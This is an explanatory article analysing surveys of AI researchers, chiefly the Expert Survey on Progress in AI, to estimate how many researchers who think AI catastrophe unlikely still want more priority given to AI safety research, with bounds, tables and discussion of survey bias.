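# Support for AI safety practices among researchers who think catastrophe unlikely

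## What do surveys ask AI researchers about catastrophe and safety?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, whether through error, misuse or goals their makers did not intend. Since 2016, several groups have surveyed people who publish AI research about how badly the technology could turn out and how much effort should go into making it safe. Many respondents put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at a few percent or less, yet a large majority (70% in an October 2023 survey) want society to give safety research more priority. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and still wants more safety research may reasonably think that even an unlikely disaster justifies the work, may be agreeing to something that demands nothing of them, or may have quite different harms in mind.

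### The main survey

Much of the evidence comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research organisation AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 round. The team collected the names of people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. They wrote to about 20,000 of these people, offering $50 for about 15 minutes' work. Between 5 and 24 October 2023, 2,778 people responded, or 15% of those with working addresses. How well they represent the rest is disputed. The 2016 and 2022 rounds used nearly the same questions but drew only on NeurIPS and ICML. The 2024 results were still unpublished in October 2025, when Katja Grace, who leads the survey, described its methods in AI Impacts'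 *FAQ*.

Respondents could not answer every question in fifteen minutes, so the organisers sent most questions to a random subset of between 5% and 50% of them. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, so if a question has only 600 answers, that is mainly because few people were shown it. A random subset gives roughly the same results as the whole sample, but with more noise. To study how answers to two questions are related, an analyst can use only the people who received both.

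### Asking for a probability

The organisers asked about catastrophe in two ways. In one, they asked every respondent to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity: "extremely good" (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing), good, neutral, bad and "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). In 2023 the median for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 9%.

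Near the end of the survey, respondents answered one of three versions of a more direct question. The first was about the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The second specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, and the third added a 100-year limit to the first. The median answer was 5% for the first and third versions and 10% for the second. These answers are inconsistent, because extinction through loss of control is one way for AI to cause extinction and so cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but a change of wording was enough to move the median by five percentage points.

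*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which put an adapted version of the plain question to an audience at Harvard, gives ESPAI's 2023 mean for that question as 16.2%, three times the median. A minority of respondents who gave very high numbers raised the mean. The mean on the five-outcome question was 9%, probably lower because respondents also had to assign probabilities to four other outcomes.

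An extinction estimate here means the probability a respondent gives to extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and it is low if it is below 5%. AI Impacts acknowledges that nobody knows how much of that probability is for literal extinction, and some respondents wrote in other disasters. The size of the low group also depends on whether it includes answers of exactly 5%. On the five-outcome question, 58% of respondents gave "extremely bad" at least 5%, so 42% gave it less. Since the median is exactly 5%, at least 8 in every 100 respondents must have answered exactly 5%, and a cutoff of "5% or less" would put all of them in the low group.

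Some surveys ask whether a catastrophe is plausible, without asking for a probability. In 2022, Michael and colleagues asked authors at computational linguistics conferences whether it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. Grace and colleagues report that 36% agreed. Someone who puts the chance at 2% could have agreed or disagreed, depending on what "plausible" means to them.

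### Asking what should be done

ESPAI's organisers asked respondents, "How much should society prioritize AI safety research ..." The options were "much less", "less", "about the same", "more" and "much more". In the 2023 survey, 1,329 people answered the question.

They had a definition in front of them. Safety research, for ESPAI, is AI-related research whose main aim is to minimise the risks of AI systems instead of making the systems more capable. The organisers gave four examples:

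- making machine learning algorithms easier for people to interpret, for the sake of safety
- studying long-term existential risks from AI
- formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification
- policy research on how to maximise the public benefits of AI

Only one of the four is explicitly about existential risk, so a researcher who doesn't take extinction risk seriously could still choose "more" because of the other three.

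The question does not mention a probability, what society would give up, or who would pay. It also leaves respondents to judge how much safety research is already being done. Two people who want the same amount will answer differently if one thinks the field is already large and the other thinks it barely exists. Answers of "more" and "much more" therefore indicate a direction, and "much more" also indicates some strength of feeling, but neither gives an amount.

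Another ESPAI question comes closer to a trade-off. Respondents read a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a very capable system may carry out a request to the letter and still produce something its user never wanted. They then rated how valuable it is to work on this problem today "compared to other problems in AI". Researchers have faced harder choices in newer surveys. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the respondents to one such survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

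Wanting more safety research is also different from wanting developers to use it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of what AI researchers agree needs study, says that better tools for managing risk do little by themselves to get anyone to adopt them. It also says that some prominent incidents of the past year were of kinds that researchers had known how to mitigate for years.

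Pre-deployment testing means checking a model for dangerous abilities or failures before release. For instance, a developer might ask a new model to break into a copy of a company's network, and withhold the model if it succeeds.

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm. For example, a chemist might try to get a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent.

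In a third-party audit, an organization independent of the developer examines the developer or its model. For example, an outside firm might rerun some of the developer's tests and publish its view on whether the developer followed its own safety rules.

Red-teaming is often part of pre-deployment testing, and an auditor may do either. Testing takes the developer's time, and an audit also takes away some of its control over what outsiders learn. Grace and colleagues report no question about any of these three practices, so evidence about them has to come from other surveys.

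### Why two percentages are not enough

If 42% of researchers have low estimates and 70% want more safety research, those two figures do not show that the sceptics want more too. People misread even a single total. TIME's *Katja Grace*, a profile of the survey's leader, summarized the 2023 results with the claim that researchers "all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research", although three in ten had not said so.

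What settles the matter is a cross-tabulation, a table showing how the answers to one question are distributed among people who gave each answer to another. Take an invented group of 100 researchers, of whom 40 have low estimates and 70 want more safety research. The group could look like this:

| Extinction estimate | Wants more | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| 5% or above | 42 | 18 | 60 |
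| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Or it could look like this:

| Extinction estimate | Wants more | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| 5% or above | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The two tables have identical totals, so reporting only the totals would hide the difference between the two groups. In the upper table, 28 of the 40 people with low estimates (70%) want more safety research, the same rate as among everyone else. In the lower table, only 10 of the 40 (25%) do, and the majority in favour consists mostly of worried people.

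The totals do limit the size of the overlap. If L people out of N have low estimates and M want more safety research, the number in both groups is at least L + M − N (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of L and M. In the invented group, the overlap is at least 40 + 70 − 100 = 10 people and at most 40, so anywhere from a quarter to all of the people with low estimates could want more safety research.

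Grace and colleagues did not publish such a table, but they have posted the anonymised answers. Everyone was asked the five-outcome question, so an analyst can pair it with nearly all of the 1,329 answers about safety research. Only about half of the respondents were asked the extinction question in its plain wording, so pairing with that question leaves about half as many answers. Adamczewski's *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* provides open-source code for working with the data.

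### Three explanations for the same tick

Even if the real table resembles the upper one, with plenty of support among people who think catastrophe unlikely, their reasons would still be unknown.

Researchers who think catastrophe unlikely may still have sound reasons to support safety practices. People insure their houses against fires they do not expect, because the loss would be ruinous and the premium is small. A researcher could think about extinction in the same way. If so, someone who puts the chance at 1% should support safety practices more strongly than someone who puts it at one in a million, and someone who puts it at exactly zero should see nothing to insure against. Support should persist when the practices require small sacrifices and give way when they require large ones. It should also be stronger for measures that would actually lower the risk.

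Another explanation is that people endorse more safety research only because the question mentions no trade-offs. Nobody asked them whose grant should shrink, or whether their own project should wait three months for a test. If this is right, support should be about as high among researchers who put the chance of catastrophe at 0% as among those who put it at 10%. It should fall sharply once a question mentions money or delay, and few of those who tick "more" would change what they work on.

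Agreement that commits a respondent to nothing is easy to confuse with acquiescence, the tendency of survey respondents to agree with a statement whatever it says. ESPAI's question leaves little room for acquiescence because it offers a scale from "much less" to "much more" rather than a statement to agree with. Surveys that list agree-or-disagree statements are more exposed to it. ESPAI respondents probably still feel a milder pull toward "more", because answering "less" to a question about safety feels a bit irresponsible.

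The remaining possibility is that respondents want protection from other harms, such as deepfakes, surveillance by authoritarian rulers or biased hiring software. This would be a correct reading of the question, since ESPAI's definition covers the risks of AI systems in general. Support for safety research should then depend on how much respondents worry about those harms and have little to do with their extinction estimates. Within the low group, only researchers alarmed by harms such as misinformation would want more safety research. They would support a measure against fraud or bias even if it had drawbacks, but might not accept the same drawbacks in a measure useful only against extinction. ESPAI collected data that could help test this. 1,345 respondents rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserves over the next thirty years, ranging from false information to a powerful AI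 system with badly set goals.

The organisers also ran an experiment in 2023, showing half of those who received the question on safety research a fifth example, about identifying and reducing bias in AI models. If respondents were choosing "more" mainly because they wanted protection from everyday harms, a reminder of one such harm might have raised support. The difference between the halves was tiny and well within chance (p = 0.56). This is only slight evidence against that explanation, because respondents may already have had bias in mind, and one extra example is unlikely to have much effect.

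These explanations are hard to separate because they share some predictions. If support for safety is the same whatever probability researchers give to extinction, that could reflect either easy agreement or worry about other harms. A survey could help distinguish the two by asking about a specific sacrifice or a specific harm. Support that persists when it requires a sacrifice rules out easy agreement, but doesn't show which harm people want to avoid. The explanations may also vary across a sample of 1,329 people, and several may apply to the same person. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 1% may think that is enough to justify more research, worry far more about deepfakes, and still object to delaying her own project.

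## How many researchers with low estimates want more safety research?

At least 29% of the researchers with low estimates in ESPAI's 2023 round wanted society to give safety research more priority. This minimum is calculated from the survey's totals by assuming that every respondent with a higher estimate also wanted more. The real figure is probably well above 29% and could be around 70%, but AI Impacts' write-ups do not include the table needed to determine it. A survey from 2019 and a small one from 2024 or later also found that many sceptical researchers favour safety work, though neither gives an exact figure for how many researchers hold both views.

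### Support rose, but the median estimate did not

The share of ESPAI respondents who wanted safety research to have more priority was 49% in 2016, 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. The breakdown by answer comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023):

| Answer | 2016 (n = 167) | 2022 (n = 263) | 2023 (n = 1,329) |
|---|---|---|---|
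| Much less | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Less | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| About the same | 38% | 20% | 22% |
| More | 35% | 35% | 36% |
| Much more | 14% | 33% | 34% |

The share answering "much more" rose from 14% to 33% in six years, while "about the same" fell from 38% to 20% and "more" hardly changed. The rounds mostly reached different people, so the table can't show who changed their mind, but the simplest reading is that many researchers moved up about one step on the scale.

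The 19-point jump between 2016 and 2022 is too large to be chance, even with samples this small, since the margin of error is about 10 points. The two-point rise from 2022 to 2023 could easily be chance. ChatGPT can't explain the earlier jump, because it came out in November 2022, after AI Impacts had collected that year's answers between June and August.

Estimates of catastrophe did not rise in step:

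| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median for "extremely bad" outcomes | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean for "extremely bad" outcomes | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| Median for "extremely good" outcomes | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Wanted more safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |

From 2022 to 2023, the share of respondents who gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance also fell, from 48% to 38%, but support for safety research did not. This suggests that support doesn't depend closely on how likely researchers think extinction is. The median probability they gave to "extremely good" outcomes halved after 2016, so they may have come to want more safety research because they were less confident of very good outcomes, not because more of them feared extremely bad ones.

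This is only weak evidence about individuals, though. A median can stay at 5% while plenty of people on either side of it change their minds, and the 2023 round drew on six publication venues instead of two. (The venues probably don't matter much: Grace and colleagues found that authors from the two original conferences held very similar opinions to the full sample.)

### Who has a low estimate?

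In 2023, 42% of the 2,704 respondents gave low estimates (under 5%), about 20% gave estimates of at least 5% but under 10%, and 38% gave estimates of 10% or more. If answers of exactly 5% also counted as low, the low group would be between 50% and 62% of respondents.

Most researchers with low estimates are optimistic about advanced AI in general. Grace and colleagues report that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and that 48% of these optimists still gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance. The other 52% of the optimists make up about 35% of the sample. The low group is 42% of the sample, so roughly five in six of its members were optimists. The rest thought bad outcomes at least as likely as good ones but gave extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance.

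Low estimates are also somewhat more common among experienced researchers. Of those with 20 or more years in their field, 52% gave an estimate below 5%, compared with 42% of all respondents. Citation count made little difference, as 44% of respondents with over 10,000 citations gave an estimate below 5%. Academics and industry researchers had the same median estimate.

Some of the low group put the chance at exactly zero. They made up 25% of all respondents in 2022. In 2023 they made up at most 36%, because 64% of respondents gave some probability to both the best and the worst outcomes.

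### What the totals imply

Out of every 100 respondents in 2023, about 70 wanted more safety research and about 58 gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance. If all 58 wanted more, the other 12 supporters came from the 42 people with lower estimates, or about 29% of that group. If some of the 58 did not, more of the 42 must have, so 29% is the minimum.

The same calculation with a 10% threshold gives a higher minimum. Out of every 100 respondents, 38 put the chance at 10% or higher. Even if all of them wanted more safety research, at least 32 of the other 62 must have wanted it too, which is about 52%.

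Using other questions, and the 2022 round, gives the following minimums:

| Round and question | Low group | Size of low group | Wanted more (whole sample) | Minimum support in low group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, "extremely bad" outcomes | below 5% | 42% | 70% | 29% |
| 2023, "extremely bad" outcomes | 5% or below | 50–62% | 70% | 40–52% |
| 2023, "extremely bad" outcomes | below 10% | 62% | 70% | 52% |
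| 2023, extinction, plain wording | below 10% | 53% | 70% | 43% |
| 2023, extinction through loss of control | below 10% | 49% | 70% | 39% |
| 2023, extinction within 100 years | below 10% | 59% | 70% | 49% |
| 2022, "extremely bad" outcomes | below 10% | 52% | 68% | 38% |
| 2022, "extremely bad" outcomes | exactly 0% | 25% | 68% | 0% |

The maximum is 100% in every row, but that is implausible. In the first row, 100% support among people with low estimates would leave only 28 supporters among the 58 people with higher estimates, so the people who thought catastrophe unlikely would be about twice as likely to support more safety research. If they were no more likely to support it than everyone else, their support was at most 70%, which gives a realistic range of 29% to 70%.

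Where the true figure falls within that range depends on how solid the support was among people at 5% or above:

| Support among people at 5% or above | Support among people below 5% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 29% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 80% | 56% |
| 70% | 70% |

Most of the low group therefore wanted more safety research, unless support among the others was higher than about 85%. It could have been that high, since people who fear a catastrophe have a reason to want work on preventing one. But that would mean few researchers who are worried about AI think that safety research already gets enough attention or doesn't help.

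Of the respondents, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad and 70% wanted more safety research, so at least 38% must have held both views. This means that at least 56% of the optimists wanted more safety research.

These figures are much less informative about people who put the chance at exactly zero. In 2022, 32% of respondents did not want more safety research, and the 25% at zero could all have been among them, or could all have wanted more. Their answers would be especially useful for working out why researchers support safety research, because they see nothing to insure against. The 2016 figures also set no minimum for support among respondents below 5%, because at least half of that year's respondents were at 5% or above and could have made up the entire 49% who wanted more.

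All of these figures assume that the people asked about safety research, about half of the sample in 2023, had the same mix of estimates as the whole sample. AI Impacts chose them at random, so any difference should be small.

Chance could plausibly have shifted the 70% by about 2.5 points and the 58% by about 2. If both errors raised the minimums, correcting for them lowers the minimum from 29% to 19% for people below 5%, and from 52% to 46% for people below 10%. The minimum for optimists would still be a narrow majority, at 51%. These margins don't account for the possibility that researchers who ignored the invitation think differently.

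### The missing table

A cross-tabulation would replace these ranges with an actual figure, but neither AI Impacts' pages on the 2022 and 2023 rounds nor Grace and colleagues' article includes one. Adamczewski (2024) used the individual answers from 2023 in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, but to study when respondents expect AI to match humans at every task or occupation. Anyone could still make the cross-tabulation from the anonymised answers.

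The most useful version would sort respondents by the probability they gave to "extremely bad" outcomes:

- exactly 0%
- above 0% but below 1%
- 1% or more but below 5%
- exactly 5%
- above 5% but below 10%
- 10% or more

For each of these rows, the table would give the number of people who chose each answer from "much less" to "much more". Exactly 5% needs its own row because so many people picked it, and so that readers can choose whether to count it as a low estimate. The counts are worth printing alongside the percentages, since 80% means little if it describes four people out of five.

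The 2023 sample is big enough to measure support among researchers with low estimates. About 560 of the 1,329 people who answered the question about safety research likely put the chance of catastrophe below 5%, which would give a margin of error of about four points. In the 2022 data, only about 65 of the people who answered that question likely put the chance at exactly zero, so the margin for them would be about 12 points.

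Repeating the exercise with the plain extinction question would also be useful, because a respondent could count a disaster short of extinction as "extremely bad".

### Lower estimates and similar support in 2019

A 2019 survey found lower estimates than ESPAI but the same level of support. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues wrote to 3,030 researchers who had papers at the 2018 NeurIPS or ICML conferences or had taken part in the 2016 ESPAI round. Of these, 524 (17%) completed at least part of the questionnaire, and 68% of respondents said that AI safety should have more priority than it did.

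Respondents to the same questionnaire gave a median probability of 2% for "extremely bad" outcomes, according to Grace and colleagues, compared with 5% in all three ESPAI rounds.

A median of 2% means that at least half of the respondents gave an estimate of 2% or lower. Out of every 100 respondents, 32 did not say that safety should have more priority. Even if all 32 were among the 50 with the lowest estimates, the other 18 (36% of the 50) must have wanted more. This minimum is higher than ESPAI's 29% and applies to people with lower estimates. The calculation again assumes that the people who answered one question were similar to those who answered the other.

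Zhang and colleagues defined safety differently from ESPAI, however. After consulting safety researchers, they described it as making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, whereas ESPAI's definition is about minimising risks. An engineer who is tired of unreliable software could want more research of the first kind without having any catastrophe in mind. Zhang and colleagues warn that the growth in support since 2016 might be due to the change of definition.

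The 2022 ESPAI round went back to the 2016 definition and still found 68% support for more safety research, so support did grow between 2016 and 2022. It is unclear how much of that growth had happened by 2019.

The 2% median has a similar problem. AI Impacts cautions that Zhang and colleagues reworded many questions, including the definition of high-level machine intelligence, and that much of their data is not directly comparable with ESPAI's. Researchers in 2019 may have been less worried than those in 2016 and 2022, or they may have been responding to different wording.

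Most respondents who were not safety specialists also wanted safety research to have more priority. Fifteen percent of respondents said they were "very familiar" with AI safety, which the questionnaire explained as having worked on it. Even if all of them wanted more priority for their own field, so did another 53% of the sample, or 62% of the non-specialists.

Outsiders can't cross-tabulate the answers to this survey. Zhang and colleagues promised respondents privacy, and because the field is small enough for people to be identifiable, they released breakdowns by demographic group instead of individual answers.

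### Researchers who call the risk overstated

Another way to find sceptics is to ask people whether others exaggerate. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) sent a questionnaire to 1,090 people and received 111 responses. The survey ran no earlier than June 2024, when one of the texts respondents had to read was published. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS. The others included about 100 PhD students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from a fellowship programme in Cambridge.

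Respondents rated nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field based the statements on objections that AI experts had raised in 42 earlier interviews. Four of them bear on support for safety work. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.)

| Statement | Agreed | Mean, safety researchers | Mean, academics | Mean, industry |
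|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Since 43% and 77% add up to 120%, at least 20% of respondents both called catastrophic risk overstated and said that technical researchers should be concerned about it. That is nearly half of those who called it overstated, and the true share could be as high as 100%. Because the same people rated both statements, this calculation doesn't need the assumption about random groups that ESPAI's does.

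These answers are compatible, because someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 3% can think that colleagues who say 50% are exaggerating and still find 3% concerning. But "overstated" is a poor substitute for a low estimate, since a researcher who says 10% might also think a colleague who says 99% is overstating the risk. A researcher can also be "concerned" without wanting a bigger budget for safety research.

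The statement about wasting time is more directly about safety work itself, and only 17% agreed with it. Even if all of them also called the risk overstated, another 26% of respondents called it overstated without agreeing that safety work wastes time. That is 60% of those who called the risk overstated, though some of them may have been neutral on whether safety work wastes time.

At least 19% of respondents agreed both that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Some of them may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't involve AGI. One respondent wrote that the top misconception is to expect catastrophe from rogue AI instead of from slow harms that build up, such as fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. Others may have been agreeing with whatever they read.

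The overlap is certain to be at least 20% among Field's 111 respondents, but the sample is small enough that the minimum for AI researchers in general could be as low as about 8%. The response rate was 10%, and Field acknowledges that people already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

Deliberately recruiting safety researchers at least doesn't inflate the overlap. If a safety researcher says that people should be concerned and that the risk is not overstated, leaving them out reduces the concerned group and the total by one each, so the minimum number of people who agreed with both statements stays the same.

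#### Support weakens with scepticism

Field found two clusters of answers. People who called catastrophic risk overstated also tended to think that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and that we can always turn them off if they behave badly. People who thought researchers should be concerned tended to expect advanced AIs to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Concern therefore seems to weaken as scepticism grows, even though many people agreed with both statements. If ESPAI's respondents are similar, support among those with low estimates is below 70%.

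Views on when to build AGI followed the same pattern. People who thought we should build it soon rated the statement about turning AIs off 3.4 on average, while those who thought we should never build it rated the statement 1.8.

The differences between occupations follow the same pattern, but they are smaller for concern than for scepticism. Safety researchers and people in industry were 2.0 points apart on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, but only 1.0 apart on whether technical researchers should be concerned. Industry respondents were the group most sceptical about catastrophic risk, and they also most firmly rejected the idea that safety work wastes time.

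These averages come from very few people. Field reports that 66.3% of respondents were academics, 16.3% worked in industry, 9.3% were safety researchers and 8.1% did something else. Those percentages fit a group of 86 people, with 14 in industry and 8 in safety. The difference between industry and academia on whether safety work wastes time could easily be due to chance. The difference between safety researchers and everyone else on whether the risk is overstated is probably too large to be due to chance.

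#### Do sceptics know the arguments?

Many respondents did not know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. Field asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and 21% knew it at least fairly well. The paper's abstract overstates this result by reporting that only 21% had heard of the term. For "scalable oversight", or ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, 58% had at most heard of the term. Even for the alignment problem, the challenge of getting AI systems to reliably pursue human values and interests, the figure was 33%.

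People who knew these terms were less sceptical. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Familiarity with instrumental convergence was weakly negatively correlated (−0.23) with calling catastrophic risk overstated, and accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. If so, learning more might lead some researchers with low estimates to raise them and to support safety research more. But the causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Grace and colleagues raise this possibility about their own data, in which respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave extinction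 a median probability of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about them little. Unfamiliarity also extended beyond safety, as 43% of Field's respondents had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in machine learning theory.

Field's questionnaire included a small test of the explanation. Each respondent read one of four short texts and then rated the statements again. Three of the texts were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern about AI risk rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the warnings had much the same effect as the news article. People can learn little about AI safety from five minutes of reading, so this result doesn't refute Field's suggestion, but it doesn't support it either.

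## How far can the survey answers be trusted?

The surveys are good enough to show that researchers with low estimates are a large group. They are much less reliable on how low those estimates are, because people are bad at putting numbers on small probabilities. They are also getting old, since the newest public ESPAI answers are from October 2023. The biggest worry about the support figures is that researchers who see no danger, and no need for more safety research, may have ignored the invitation.

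### Are sceptics missing from the sample?

In 2023 AI Impacts had working addresses for 18,459 researchers, and 15,681 of them did not answer any questions. This is a problem if their views differ from the respondents'.

If researchers with low estimates were less likely to respond, whatever they thought of safety research, ESPAI undercounts them but still measures their support correctly. The undercount could be large:

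| How often people below 5% responded, compared with others | True share below 5% |
|---|---|
| Equally often | 42% |
| Half as often | 59% |
| A third as often | 68% |

Nonresponse would be a bigger problem if the researchers who didn't respond were mainly those who think catastrophe unlikely and don't want more safety research. Suppose they were half as likely to respond as researchers who also think catastrophe unlikely but do want more. If the survey then found 70% support among respondents who think catastrophe unlikely, the true figure for that group would be about 54%.

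AI Impacts tried to keep people's opinions from determining who took part. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Grace and colleagues explain that the team also tested payment by offering $50 to about 1,000 researchers and nothing to another 1,000. The group offered money responded substantially more often, and the team then offered $50 to everyone. Payment helps because $50 appeals to an indifferent researcher about as much as to a worried one.

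The invitation linked to earlier rounds and named the organisers' affiliations, so recipients could have guessed what the survey would cover. In 2022 Katja Grace tried different logos on the invitation, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about extinction. All the combinations got early response rates of 8–9%. She cautions that this wasn't a careful experiment, because she changed other parts of the invitation at the same time.

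In 2023, 492 researchers opened the survey, saw the questions and left without answering any. If all of them had low estimates, counting them would raise the low group from 42% to 51%. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end.

It is harder to learn about people who never opened the survey. In 2024 Grace gave invitees a link where they could explain why they were declining. According to AI Impacts, only 12 of the tens of thousands invited used it. Two of the 12 said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as advocacy for slowing AI progress. Twelve people are far too few to estimate a percentage, but some researchers clearly do decline because of their opinions.

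### Comparing respondents with non-respondents

Grace and colleagues looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Some groups were underrepresented, but their estimates give little sign that the survey missed many sceptics:

| Group | Presence among respondents | Estimates of its members who responded |
|---|---|---|
| Industry researchers | 61% as common as among non-respondents | Same median as academics (5%) |
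| Women | 66% as common as among non-respondents | Less extreme in both directions |
| Authors with 1,000+ citations | 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee | 41% below 5%, compared with 42% overall |
| People in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee | Higher (median of 10% for extinction among people who studied in Asia, 5% for Europe and North America) |

More answers from women would probably have enlarged the low group slightly, but only about one invitee in ten was a woman, and more answers from Asia would have shrunk the group. The comparison is limited because two academics of the same age, sex and citation count can disagree completely about AI, and those views don't appear in public records.

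A better test is to look at respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines, meaning the topic had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median estimate for extinction was also 5%, so enthusiasts for AI safety can't be responsible for the overall median. At most half of this uninterested group gave estimates below 5%. Uninterested people who responded may still differ from those who didn't, but they had no strong reason to seek the survey out.

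One table in the article's appendix suggests that interest makes a much bigger difference, but the table is probably wrong. It lists 71% of people who had thought a lot about the subject as giving "extremely bad" outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of people who had thought little. The next table gives a median of 5% for people who had thought more, which is impossible if 71% of them were above 10%. The 71% is also inconsistent with the figure for the whole sample, since it would leave almost nobody at 10% or higher among the third of respondents who had given the subject moderate thought.

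### Do the questions inflate the estimates?

Several researchers criticised the 2023 round when its results came out. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read the questions and declined to take part. He said many of the questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective".

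Dietterich objected in particular to questions that tell respondents to assume HLMI will exist, as the five-outcome question does. Not every researcher expects it to. Someone who gives HLMI a 50% chance of ever existing, and a 6% chance of an extremely bad outcome if it does, would answer 6% even though their overall estimate is about 3%. The 42% figure therefore leaves out some people whose overall estimate is low. But the separate extinction question doesn't make this assumption, and its median was still 5%.

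Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He complained that the survey asks about extinction without saying how it would happen, what the AI could do, or when. His complaint is a good reason to doubt that anyone could answer carefully, but it's less clear that the vagueness made the numbers too high. The median was higher, at 10%, in the version of the question that named a cause (humans being unable to control AI).

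Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts had not invited researchers from FAccT or AIES, two leading conferences on AI ethics. These researchers may worry more about discrimination than extinction. If so, inviting them would probably have added people who think catastrophe unlikely but still want more safety research.

Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts has received funding from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible and has made AI risk one of its main causes. Grace replied in the October 2025 FAQ that funding for such surveys has been easy to find, so her team has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to respondents. The funding is a reason to check the questions and data, which are public, but it doesn't show that the answers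 are biased.

Grace also disputed that the survey concentrates on extinction. Half of the respondents read about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction. She agrees that the forecasts are unreliable, but collects them because people often claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, and the answers show that this is false. An explanation of why researchers support safety practices also depends more on what they believe than on whether they are right.

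If the critics are right that the questions inflate the estimates, the support for safety research is more striking. For example, if better questions had led 60% of researchers to give estimates below 5%, and 70% of all researchers still wanted more safety research, then at least half of those with low estimates would have to want it, up from the earlier minimum of 29%.

### A rival survey and its response rate

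O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking researchers for predictions at all. They argue that this treats researchers as if they had special access to the future, hides their uncertainty, and leaves no room for them to describe the risks in other terms. They have a point about uncertainty, since an answer of 5% could be a firm estimate or a rough guess. They ran their own survey in June and July 2024, with an open question about what worries people most. Few respondents named existential risk, but this doesn't contradict ESPAI's median, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and worry more about something more likely.

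Grace's FAQ calls the rival survey's methods worse in most relevant ways, and puts its response rate at 4%, compared with ESPAI's 15%. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. The two sides are counting different things, and ESPAI's 15% also leaves out email addresses that didn't work. Using every address contacted gives a fairer comparison:

| | ESPAI 2023 (20,066 addresses) | O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 (99,516 addresses) |
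|---|---|---|
| Opened or started | 3,270 (16%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished | 2,650 (13%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Included in the results | 2,778 (14%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

Grace's 4% is the share of invitees whose answers O'Donovan and colleagues analysed, while 7.6% of invitees started the survey. ESPAI's response rate was at least twice as high on every measure. Grace also notes that O'Donovan's team apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys. The team explains that it kept only completed surveys from people who had clicked "yes" on a consent form.

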